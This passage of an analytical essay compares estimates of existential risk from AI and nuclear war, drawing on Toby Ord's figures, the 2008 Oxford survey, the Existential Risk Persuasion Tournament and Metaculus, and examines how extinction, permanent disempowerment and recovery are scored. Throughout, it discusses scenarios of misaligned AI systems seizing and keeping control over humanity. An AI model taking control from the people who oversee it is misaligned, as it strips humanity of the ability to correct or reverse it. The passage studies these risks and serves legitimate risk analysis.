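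The second factor may have changed too. An AI that could take over the world is by definition more dangerous than one that is only smarter than people, which is a reason to raise the 20%. An earlier arrival would also leave less time to solve alignment. But current models often write out their reasoning in words people can read, which Ord calls an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. He thinks research that gives up this advantage for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done.

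The second factor would have to fall by about half to keep the total near 10%. Ord would rather reduce the first, the chance that superintelligence arrives. He supports a moratorium that would end only if society found a compelling case for resuming development, and he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree on one. If a moratorium brought the chance of arrival back to 50%, his estimate would return to 10% without progress on alignment.

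## What surveys find when they ask about each outcome separately

Ord's factors are one person's judgment, but a few surveys have asked groups of people how likely each cause is to kill a large part of humanity and how likely it is to kill everyone or nearly everyone. Dividing the second probability by the first roughly shows how often respondents expect such a disaster to end in extinction. If respondents agree with Ord, this ratio should be low for nuclear war and natural pandemics and much higher for AI.

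### The 2008 Oxford survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire from a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of each disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. The last column shows the median for extinction divided by the median for a billion deaths.

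| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
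| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

Respondents thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. They thought a natural pandemic was as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but only one-hundredth as likely to cause extinction. Ord's table, published twelve years later, shows the same pattern. The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%, slightly above Ord's 1 in 6, even though his figure also covers collapse and dystopia.

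The ratio of 100% for AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from two medians that happen to be equal in a survey where many people probably answered in round numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents, and they advise readers to treat the results with caution. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If people who thought extinction impossible tended to skip that question, the medians for extinction are too high.

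### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022 and published it in 2023. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting mostly short-range political and economic questions. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their answers. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer.

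In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the catastrophe question asks for the chance that nuclear weapons will cause more than 10% of the humans alive at the start of a five-year period to die by the end of it. The extinction question asks for the chance that they will "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the same two thresholds for AI.

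The institute kept the corresponding questions about pathogens out of the main tournament, because a written argument about how a disease could kill everyone might help somebody create such a disease. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants answered these questions without discussion in surveys before and after the tournament. The table gives medians for 2100. The pathogen figures come from the later survey. The experts in each row specialize in that row's cause.

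| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | About 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 73 superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
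| Natural pathogens | 73 superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | 7 biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The superforecasters' ratio for AI is almost ten times their ratio for nuclear weapons, and the experts' is about three and a half times. The two groups disagree about engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' ratio for AI is 14 times their ratio for engineered pathogens, while the biorisk experts' ratio for engineered pathogens is higher than the AI experts' ratio for AI. The experts' result fits Ord's view that engineered pandemics are an exception among the older risks, but it depends on seven people's answers. The superforecasters' ratio was also unstable, because their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys while their estimate of catastrophe changed much less.

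The superforecasters reproduced the reversal from 2008 almost exactly. They thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, but their ratio for extinction was similar, at between five and six. Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. He and the superforecasters agree on the ratio between nuclear and natural risks, but not on the ratios between risks in general, as Hadshar claims they do. Both rank AI above nuclear war, but Ord's ratio is about twenty times theirs.

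Some of that difference comes from Ord counting futures in which people survive under AI control, but this probably can't explain all of it. Even if only a quarter of his 10% for AI were extinction, in line with Greenblatt's estimate of what follows a takeover, that 2.5% would still be 25 times his total estimate for nuclear war.

#### A coincidence with Ord's factors

The superforecasters' ratios, 1.9% for nuclear war and 18% for AI, are very close to Ord's second factors of 2% and 20%. The match for AI is a coincidence, because Ord's 20% is conditional on someone building a smarter-than-human AI, whereas the tournament's 18% is conditional on an AI disaster that has already killed more than 800 million people.

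A follow-up survey came closer to Ord's question by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparably profound effect, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A quarter of Ord's 20% would be 5%, so the experts may not be far from him when both estimates cover the same outcome. The superforecasters' estimate is clearly far below his, mostly because they disagree with him about what happens after the AI arrives.

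#### Where the groups disagree

Comparing the two columns also shows where the groups disagree. On nuclear weapons, the experts' median for catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction is more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict, and the participants' written arguments support this. Some participants expected a catastrophic winter even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. Those who gave low figures for extinction pointed to the Southern Hemisphere, the Arctic and isolated Pacific islands as places where people might survive, as Ord does.

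Experts and superforecasters disagree about AI mostly over whether a catastrophe will happen at all. The experts' median estimate is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction, which is a fairly similar ratio.

In a separate survey by the institute, college graduates put the probability of nuclear catastrophe at 10% and of nuclear extinction at 2%. Their ratio of extinction to catastrophe, 20%, is almost three times the nuclear experts' ratio and higher than the superforecasters' ratio for AI. The public is evidently less likely than people who have studied the question to believe that humanity would almost certainly survive a nuclear catastrophe.

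The ratios also rise with the length of the forecast.

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI, experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 2% | 4% | 7% |

The rise makes sense for AI, because a system able to kill nearly everyone would need to be far more capable than those of 2022. The rise for nuclear weapons is more surprising. It fits Ord's worry that future arsenals could be much larger, but the figures for 2030 are too small to support strong conclusions.

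#### How far to trust either group

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored both groups on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. They did about equally well, so the results don't settle which side deserves more trust. Those questions test judgment about the next few years, and the scores provide little evidence of how well either group can predict how deadly a catastrophe would be, which nobody can check until one happens.

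The participants who best predicted other people's answers were less worried about extinction from AI. The ratio for AI falls from 18% to 5% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and from 25% to 8% among the top fifth of AI experts. These groups are small, with only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters were mainly better at predicting one another, which might show only that they know one another well.

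The forecasts also predate most of the recent progress in AI. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, and some of the lower estimates relied on the argument that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough beyond the methods of the time. A superforecaster who has since dropped that argument should give a higher chance of catastrophe from AI. It is less clear whether the ratio should rise too, since a more capable AI could more easily cause both outcomes.

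### Why the ratios are only approximate

A ratio of two medians is not the median respondent's view of how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. The person in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on the other. Suppose three people answer as follows:

| Respondent | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
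| C | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **1%** | **50%** |

Dividing the medians gives 10%, although the median respondent thinks half of such catastrophes would end in extinction. This method can produce a figure that is too high or too low. The proper method is to divide each person's answers first and then take the median of those ratios.

Superforecasters' answers probably get the direction of the difference between AI and nuclear weapons right, because 88 of them answered every question and the gap is nearly tenfold. The experts' comparison is weaker because nuclear specialists supplied one ratio and AI specialists the other, so part of the difference may reflect differences between the two groups.

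### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, avoids the problem by asking for the conditional probability directly. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. In late 2025, the combined forecast of 309 people was 30%. The combined forecast was 5% from 196 people on the series' nuclear question (2018), 7% from 166 on biological catastrophes, and 1% from only 18 on natural pandemics (2024).

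As in the other surveys, the estimate for AI is higher than the one for nuclear war, and the estimate for natural pandemics is the lowest. Here the AI estimate is six times the one for nuclear war, but the size of that gap is less certain because the AI forecast changes a good deal. It was 22% on Metaculus in August 2025, a few months before the 30% forecast.

A loss of 95% would leave about 400 million people, 500 times as many as in Rodriguez's most severe case, so these are not estimates of extinction. A separate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), uses the tournament's threshold. It drew a forecast of 2% from 76 people, which is between the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts.

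Forecasters have little reason to be careful with such questions. The AI question in the Ragnarök series is due to resolve in June 2101, and no forecaster would be alive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction.

### Questions that combine outcomes

Some surveys of AI researchers use a broader outcome than extinction. Aird's (2020) database of estimates includes a 2017 survey of authors at two machine-learning conferences, which recorded a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)". In its later surveys, the research group AI Impacts put extinction and severe disempowerment into one question.

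That wording is closer than the tournament's to Ord's entry for AI, because it includes futures in which people survive but lack control. But it combines extinction and survival without control into one number. A researcher who expects an AI takeover to kill everyone and another who expects it to spare everyone can give the same answer, so the surveys can't show how researchers would divide the risk between the two outcomes. The surveys also cover only AI, so they provide no comparable figure for nuclear war.

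Aird's database also contains Pamlin and Armstrong's own estimates from 2015, which did not come from a survey. They define an "infinite impact" as the end of all human life or a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and they put the chance of one within a century at 0.005% for nuclear war and 0–10% for AI. This outcome includes unrecoverable collapse, as a risk budget should, but again combines it with extinction.

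David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, used the broadest outcome in his model of nuclear war. He asked 31 researchers how much a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential, and seven replied, including Denkenberger himself. His model combines their answers with an estimate of the chance of war and gives an expected loss of about 0.29% of that potential per year. At a constant rate, the loss would be about 25% over a century, or 250 times Ord's entry. Anders Sandberg's version of the model gives 0.051% per year, or about 5% over a century. Seven replies are very little evidence. The question also lets respondents count lasting damage in a world that recovers, which may explain part of the difference from Ord.

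### What a count of deaths misses

The tournament's questions are easy to judge afterwards because they depend only on how many people die and when. A risk budget instead covers the loss of humanity's future, and an event can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

| What happens | How the tournament would score it | In a budget like Ord's |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take permanent control and nobody dies | Neither catastrophe nor extinction | Counts |
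| AI systems kill most people and keep a million alive under permanent control | Catastrophe | Counts |
| AI systems keep 4,000 people alive indefinitely | Extinction | Counts |
| A nuclear war leaves 800 million people, who rebuild | Catastrophe | Does not count |
| A nuclear war leaves 800 million people, whose descendants never rebuild | Catastrophe | Counts |
| A nuclear war in 2095 leaves survivors who die out in 2150 | Catastrophe | Counts |

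The threshold of 5,000 people is a reasonable substitute for extinction after a war or a pandemic, because it lies below the range in which Rodriguez thought extinction became more likely than not. It works less well for AI, because a few thousand people might survive under an AI's protection for as long as the AI exists. They would be permanently disempowered, but they would count as extinct under the tournament's definition.

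The threshold also lowers estimates of extinction risk from AI. One team pointed out that about ten thousand people, twice the threshold, live in isolated groups that don't depend on the rest of the world. Others argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt these people down than to exterminate raccoons. These are good arguments against extinction, but they don't show that AI is unlikely to permanently disempower humanity.

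Another team thought that AI systems that involved themselves in human affairs would probably aim "to control and not destroy", because people could be useful to them. The team gave this as a reason for a lower forecast, but Ord's budget counts such an outcome as an existential catastrophe, and his own account of why AI might not cause extinction is similar. The tournament's 0.38% and 3% therefore don't measure how likely participants thought humanity was to lose control to AI. A takeover that spared most people would be missing from both columns, and so from the ratio.

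The estimates for nuclear war have the opposite gap. The low ratios support the view that nuclear catastrophes would rarely cause extinction, but they do not show that respondents expected the survivors to recover. A participant who thought half of all nuclear catastrophes would permanently end civilization could give the same two answers as one who expected recovery every time. None of these surveys measures unrecoverable collapse separately, so they cannot show whether it makes up most of the existential risk from nuclear war.

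Metaculus has come closest, with questions about what happens after a very large loss of population. Its *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) gives 1,300 years as the time needed to get back above a billion. The same page shows a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million this century. That is much more pessimistic than Rodriguez, perhaps because the forecasters included causes such as AI that could pursue the survivors.

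Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* give a 60.6% chance of recovery by that date if extinction does not follow within 20 years. The figure is fragile, since it comes from only 31 forecasters and was 75% when there were 28. Together, the 22% and the 60.6% imply about a 47% chance of recovery by 3000 and a 31% chance that people survive the first 20 years but do not reach five billion in time. That 31% is not a forecast of unrecoverable collapse, because many recoveries would miss the deadline if going from foraging to industry takes about 5,000 years, as Jehn estimates, and a rebuilt civilization might prefer to stay smaller. The questions also do not separate a fall caused by nuclear war from one caused by AI, so their answers cannot supply an estimate for either cause in a risk budget.

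## Whether the categories are applied consistently

The surveys cannot show whether authors hold nuclear war and AI to the same standard, but a reader can check how each author scores outcomes. A consistent author gives the same score to two futures that differ only in their cause. Authors could be inconsistent in how they score survivors, allow for recovery, treat partial losses, credit indirect effects, or attribute a disaster that has two causes.

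### The same survivors after a war and after a takeover

A nuclear war could kill everyone except 5,000 people living without industry on a remote island. AI systems could also kill everyone except these islanders, and run the rest of the planet while leaving the island alone. Humanity is not extinct in either case. An author who counts only the AI case as an existential catastrophe seems to be judging the islanders' lives differently, even though they are the same in both cases.

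A war that left 5,000 survivors would probably be scored the same as permanent AI control over 5,000 people. On Rodriguez's estimates, the war's survivors would probably die out, and Ord counts extinction as an existential catastrophe, as he does permanent AI control. On Vermeer's more hopeful view, a few thousand people could revive the species, so the war might not count. The scores clearly differ when many more people survive. Most authors expect 800 million survivors of a war to recover, but Ord counts the loss in full if 800 million people live under permanent AI control.

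The best reply is that a risk budget measures what happens to humanity afterwards, and the number of people alive on a given day is only indirect evidence of that. Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response to Vermeer's study, that people who lose control to an AI will probably never regain it. The AI would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. Survivors of a takeover would therefore remain in danger for much longer than the soot from a nuclear war would take to clear.

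This is a good reply, but it depends on the probability of recovery. Under Ord's test, both disasters count if each group has a 10% chance of ever running its own civilization again and otherwise dies out, but neither counts if that chance is 90%. The test treats the two causes alike, so any inconsistency must come from how an author estimates the chance of recovery.

### Whether AI gets the same discount for recovery

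Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war only a 2% chance of ending human potential, and gives smarter-than-human AI a 20% chance of taking control from humanity. A critic could say that the AI estimate leaves out the chance that people later regain control.

Ord's 20% estimate for AI is meant to count only permanent losses. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was asking for the chance that "we lose our whole potential", which matches his question about nuclear war. But he supports the two estimates with different kinds of evidence. For nuclear war, he considered where people would survive and whether industry could continue there. For AI, he cited the difficulty of alignment and the way human abilities gave people power over other animals. Both points about AI are reasons to think that people might lose control, but they provide little evidence about whether people could regain it.

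A small chance that people could reverse an AI takeover would barely change Ord's 10% estimate for AI. A 5% chance would lower it to 9.5%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 5%. If people recovered from 98% of takeovers, which is the share of nuclear wars Ord expects humanity's potential to survive, the estimate would fall to 0.2%. That would be twice his estimate for nuclear war, instead of a hundred times.

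Few people would defend 98%, because an AI regime, unlike soot, could work to prevent a comeback. The calculation shows how much the result depends on permanence. An author who thinks takeovers are almost never reversible should state that as a separate estimate, so readers can replace it with their own.

### Whether damaged futures count

Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI includes futures in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, without control. His nuclear estimate leaves out futures in which people rebuild a world that is permanently less free or less kind, even though people survive with lasting damage in both cases.

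Ord's defence is that he uses one threshold, which requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). A rebuilt world worth 90% as much as the old one is far from meeting that threshold, but a future run entirely for an AI's purposes could easily meet it.

But a single threshold can still distort the comparison between AI and nuclear war. Suppose an AI takeover leaves 20% of the future's value, while a world rebuilt after nuclear war keeps 90%. An author who counts only the takeover as an existential catastrophe treats the 20% as zero and the 90% as 100%. This overstates the loss from AI by a quarter and leaves out most of the expected loss from nuclear war.

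Ord accepts that partial losses matter. When Koehler suggested that a much smaller habitable area might reduce humanity's chance of ever leaving the Earth, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that halving humanity's potential would be "half as bad" as an outright existential catastrophe. He agreed that this could change the analysis, though he doubted that the loss would be so large. His table gives only the chance of an existential catastrophe, so it leaves out partial losses.

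The choice of outcomes can also change how much people seem to disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people concerned about AI and sceptics differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The institute also asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The longer period probably explains part of this agreement. Still, many sceptics evidently see a substantial chance that AI will do serious and lasting harm that would not be counted in an estimate of existential catastrophe.

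### Later disasters that a war makes more likely

A nuclear war that humanity survives could leave behind hostile governments, weaker institutions and a new arms race. If one of those governments later builds a misaligned AI that takes over, a table sorted by immediate cause lists the loss under AI and attributes none of it to the war.

Ord handles such effects separately. He calls a condition that raises other risks a "risk factor" and measures it by how much total risk would fall if the condition disappeared. He told Wiblin and colleagues that ruling out war between great powers would lower this century's existential risk by about a tenth, an absolute reduction of roughly 1 in 60, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* takes a similar approach, citing the Second World War, which left two rival superpowers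 whose competition sped up rocketry and produced thousands of nuclear weapons.

Contributions measured this way can overlap. If a war matters only because it makes an AI disaster more likely, preventing either the war or the AI disaster would remove the same risk. Adding the two contributions would count that risk twice.

Ord was sceptical of many "double catastrophes", since two independent disasters with a 1% chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. One of his examples is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that multiplies another risk by ten. If the other risk is his 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, the possibility of warming adds less than 0.005 percentage points. But if a source of international tension raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add about 1.3 points. Indirect effects therefore matter most when they increase risks that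 are already large.

The same reasoning could make nuclear war much more important than Ord's 0.1% suggests. His figures imply a 4.9% chance of a full-scale war that does not end human potential. If such a war raised the chance of a later existential catastrophe by a hypothetical ten percentage points, that would add 0.49 points to the total risk, about five times the direct entry for nuclear war. If the later catastrophe came after the century the table covers, neither the nuclear entry nor the AI entry would include it.

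A war could also lower the table's entry for AI. If it destroyed the factories that make advanced chips and delayed smarter-than-human AI until after the period the table covers, AI could not cause a catastrophe within that period. The entry would be lower even if the danger had only moved to a later century.

Counting direct risks and risk factors separately is consistent, as long as nobody compares one cause's direct risk with another's total influence. Even if nuclear war accounted for all of the 1 in 60 risk that Ord attributes to great-power war, his estimate for AI would be six times as high. AI can also be a risk factor, since it could help people start wars or make pathogens.

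### Disasters with more than one cause

A terrorist might use AI to design a virus, or a faulty AI warning might start a nuclear war. Ord's table has entries for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and unaligned AI, but no stated rule for such cases. Michael Aird, who posted *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* under the name MichaelA, lists five kinds of AI disaster that the AI entry might cover:

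- An AI does not try to follow its operators' instructions or values, and may seize power.
- An AI tries to follow them but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- An AI successfully serves operators whose aims are bad for everyone else.
- An AI serves the values people think they have, which turn out not to be the ones they should have or would have after reflection.
- An AI with no goals of its own causes harm indirectly, for example by destabilizing nuclear strategy.

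Aird saw three ways to read Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI: it covers all five kinds, it covers only some because Ord considers the others negligible, or it covers only some because Ord did not estimate the others. Aird doubted the second reading, since the table includes a risk as small as one in a billion. He tentatively thought that at least the first four kinds could contribute substantially, so under the third reading the total risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

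The terrorist's virus fits Aird's third kind, and the faulty warning fits the second or fifth, depending on what the AI was doing. Both may also belong in Ord's older entries for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He based much of the pandemic estimate on dangerous methods becoming available to more people, which AI could speed up. His 5% chance of nuclear war does not exclude wars that AI helps to start. If his AI entry also covers these disasters, he counts them twice.

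Suppose AI is essential to half of the 1 in 30 risk Ord assigns to engineered pandemics. Moving that half to AI would raise the AI entry from 10% to 11.7% and lower the pandemic entry from 3.3% to 1.7%. AI would then be seven times as risky as engineered pandemics instead of three times, with no change in the total. Counting that half under both headings would add 1.7 percentage points to the total without any new danger. Even if every nuclear war began with an AI error, moving the whole nuclear war entry to AI would raise the AI entry only from 10% to 10.1%.

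The three routes to extinction in Vermeer's study for RAND could each also be listed under another category in a table like Ord's. *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk* uses the word "contributor" in its title, which avoids attributing the whole risk to either AI or war.

Forecasters have tried several rules for deciding what caused a catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe from any source and then about one "directly caused by AI". *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Metaculus question that counts disasters "resulting principally from the deployment of" AI. A disaster caused by a virus that AI designed and a person released might count under Metaculus's rule but not under the institute's.

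Forecasts in the Metaculus series can be checked for consistency. Forecasters first estimate the chance that the population falls by at least 10% within five years, and then the chance that AI is responsible if it does. If every disaster has exactly one principal cause, the second kind of estimate, added up across all causes, cannot exceed 100%. A higher total would mean that forecasters were counting some disasters twice or being inconsistent.

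Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the chance of AI killing about a billion people by then at less than 5%. The difference of at least 3.5 percentage points could include pandemics or wars in which AI played a part, as well as disasters without AI.

A clear table would give mixed cases their own line and base each one's chance of recovery on the state of the world it leaves behind. For example, if an AI error starts a nuclear war but leaves no AI in control, the 2% applies rather than the 20%.

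### When a label names the wrong outcome

People often report Ord's 1 in 6 as a chance of extinction alone. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) has "extinction" in its headline, although its opening correctly says that Ord estimated the chance of "existential catastrophe". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports a one-sixth chance of human extinction "if we don't move to reduce these threats". That condition is also wrong, because Ord's figure for a world that mostly ignores the risks is 1 in 3.

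Ord's wording has sometimes encouraged readers to mistake his estimates for estimates of extinction. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he gives 1 in 6 as the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years" and adds that this may be "the end". The web page for his interview with Wiblin and colleagues lists his estimate of "unaligned AI causing human extinction" among its topics, though his estimate was not of extinction.

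Public discussion of AI in September 2026 mixed the outcomes further. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates for human extinction of more than 10% within a decade from Hubinger and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton. It also reports a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things will go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all that includes people using AI for biological weapons. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) strictly as the probability of AI causing human extinction. Shendruk also says Hubinger's estimate runs to 2030, although Hubinger had said within the next decade.

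The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, merges two outcomes that Christiano kept separate. The article quotes him on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is permanent disempowerment and which people might survive. According to Axios, he expected a permanent loss of control if people built superintelligence without better alignment, and added that "most people could die" as a result.

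Other wording does not specify the outcome. Benthall (2026) takes the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase used by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and asks which outcomes could be similarly bad. Ord's scheme offers an answer, but a reader who thinks comfortable disempowerment is far better than death would not accept it.

A 2023 statement quoted in Scientific American says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority alongside "other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions extinction only for AI, so a reader could easily conclude that AI might kill everyone while pandemics and nuclear war could only damage society. The statement gives no estimates for any of the three.

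The choice of category can affect calculations. Gowers notes that cutting the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct, since the world has more than eight billion people. If the reduction applied to AI takeover instead, and a takeover killed half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, the figure would be about four million. If it applied to disempowerment without deaths, the figure would be zero, though the loss of humanity's future might be almost as large as in extinction.

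### Rescoring Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war

A fairer comparison would allow for recovery and partial losses on both sides. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people reverse an AI takeover and recover everything, and that the remaining takeovers leave 20% of the future's value. The expected loss from AI is then:

10% × 0.95 × 0.80 = 7.6%

The earlier nuclear war example, in which a recovered world is worth 90% as much as one that avoided the war, gave 0.59%. The ratio between the two risks falls from 100 to about 13.

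The 5%, 20% and 90% are illustrations, not estimates from Ord or anyone else. Most of the change in the ratio comes from the nuclear war entry, which becomes almost six times as large when damage to recovered worlds is counted. The two allowances for AI reduce the AI entry by about a quarter. The table shows how the ratio changes with other values.

| Chance that people reverse a takeover | Value left if they do not | Expected loss from AI | Ratio if recovered worlds after a war keep full value | Ratio if they keep 90% | Ratio if they keep 80% |
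|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 9.5% | 95 | 16 | 8.8 |
| 5% | 20% | 7.6% | 76 | 13 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 20% | 4.0% | 40 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 25 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

AI stays ahead in every row except the last, and even there it stays ahead if worlds that recover from a war keep their full value.

These results also depend on how much value an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. If a takeover has a 5% chance of being reversed and otherwise leaves 20% of the future's value, it destroys 76% of the expected value. That is above Greaves's lower threshold of 50% but below her suggested 90%, so an estimate that used the 90% threshold would exclude such takeovers.

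The comparison still favours AI in one respect. It counts lasting damage in worlds where humanity recovers from a nuclear war, but not in worlds where humanity stays in charge after building smarter-than-human AI. The chance of the latter kind of world is 40% on Ord's figures. If AI left such a world 10% less valuable, through permanent inequality for example, the expected loss from AI would rise from 7.6% to 11.6%. If AI instead made it 19% more valuable, the gain would cancel the entire 7.6% loss. Counting these effects would require the author to judge whether AI is good or bad overall, a much larger question than how to score its catastrophes.

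### What would put nuclear war first

No estimate of the damage from a nuclear war could reverse the order by itself. Even if a war were certain to destroy the entire future, a 5% chance of war would give an expected loss of 5%, which is still below 7.6%. If the average war destroyed 11.8% of the future's value, as in the illustration, the chance of war would have to exceed 64% to reverse the order.

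Changes on the AI side alone could do it, but they would have to be large. If a lasting takeover left 20% of the future's value, people would have to reverse about 93% of takeovers. If people reversed only 5% of takeovers, a lasting one would have to leave about 94% of the value. Someone who thinks people would flourish under AI rule, and that little would be lost by their having no control, might accept the 94% figure.

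Nuclear war could more plausibly rank ahead of AI if smarter-than-human AI were less likely to take control. With the other inputs unchanged, that chance would have to be below about 1.6%, compared with Ord's 20%. A reader who finds the usual arguments for misalignment weak could accept a figure that low without believing anything unusual about recovery.

Several smaller changes could also combine to put nuclear war first. If the overall risk from AI were 2%, a figure that Ord considers not very different from his own, the expected loss from AI would be 1.5% with the illustrative allowances. If the chance of nuclear war were 10% and recovered worlds kept 80% of their value, the expected loss from nuclear war would be about 2.2%.

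### Why Ord's figures do not yield an extinction-only table

Counting only extinction would avoid many of these problems, but nobody can derive extinction-only estimates from Ord's published figures, because he gives one number for each cause without saying how much of it is extinction.

Ord's remarks about individual causes do not show what share of each risk estimate is extinction. He defined the 2% for nuclear war as the chance that it ends human potential. He then agreed when Koehler described it as the chance that people "actually go extinct", but later said that an unrecoverable collapse would count too. He also declined to claim that AI is an extinction risk, which does not mean he put the chance of extinction from AI at zero.

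The missing shares could change the comparison a great deal, as four illustrations show.

| Share of AI entry that is extinction | Share of nuclear entry that is extinction | Extinction risk from AI | Extinction risk from nuclear war | AI ÷ nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 190 |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.01% | 250 |
| 25% | 100% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 25 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

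An extinction-only table could widen the gap between AI and nuclear war or reverse it. The 25% for AI matches Greenblatt's estimate, but Ord has not endorsed it. The survey ratios would not solve the problem either, because they start from disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity and reflect the views of people other than Ord.

*Extinction of the human species* addresses extinction directly. It covers what could kill everyone and how likely that is, and reports experts' estimates where they exist. This avoids converting one kind of estimate into another, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which may be most of the risk that Ord sees in AI.

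### How far real differences explain the scores

A defender of Ord could say that AI and nuclear war deserve different scores because a nuclear war ends, whereas an AI can keep acting to protect its position. This is a strong reason to assign AI a lower chance of recovery, but it does not justify leaving that chance unstated. It also has no bearing on whether lasting damage after a nuclear war should count, or on where an AI-designed pandemic belongs.

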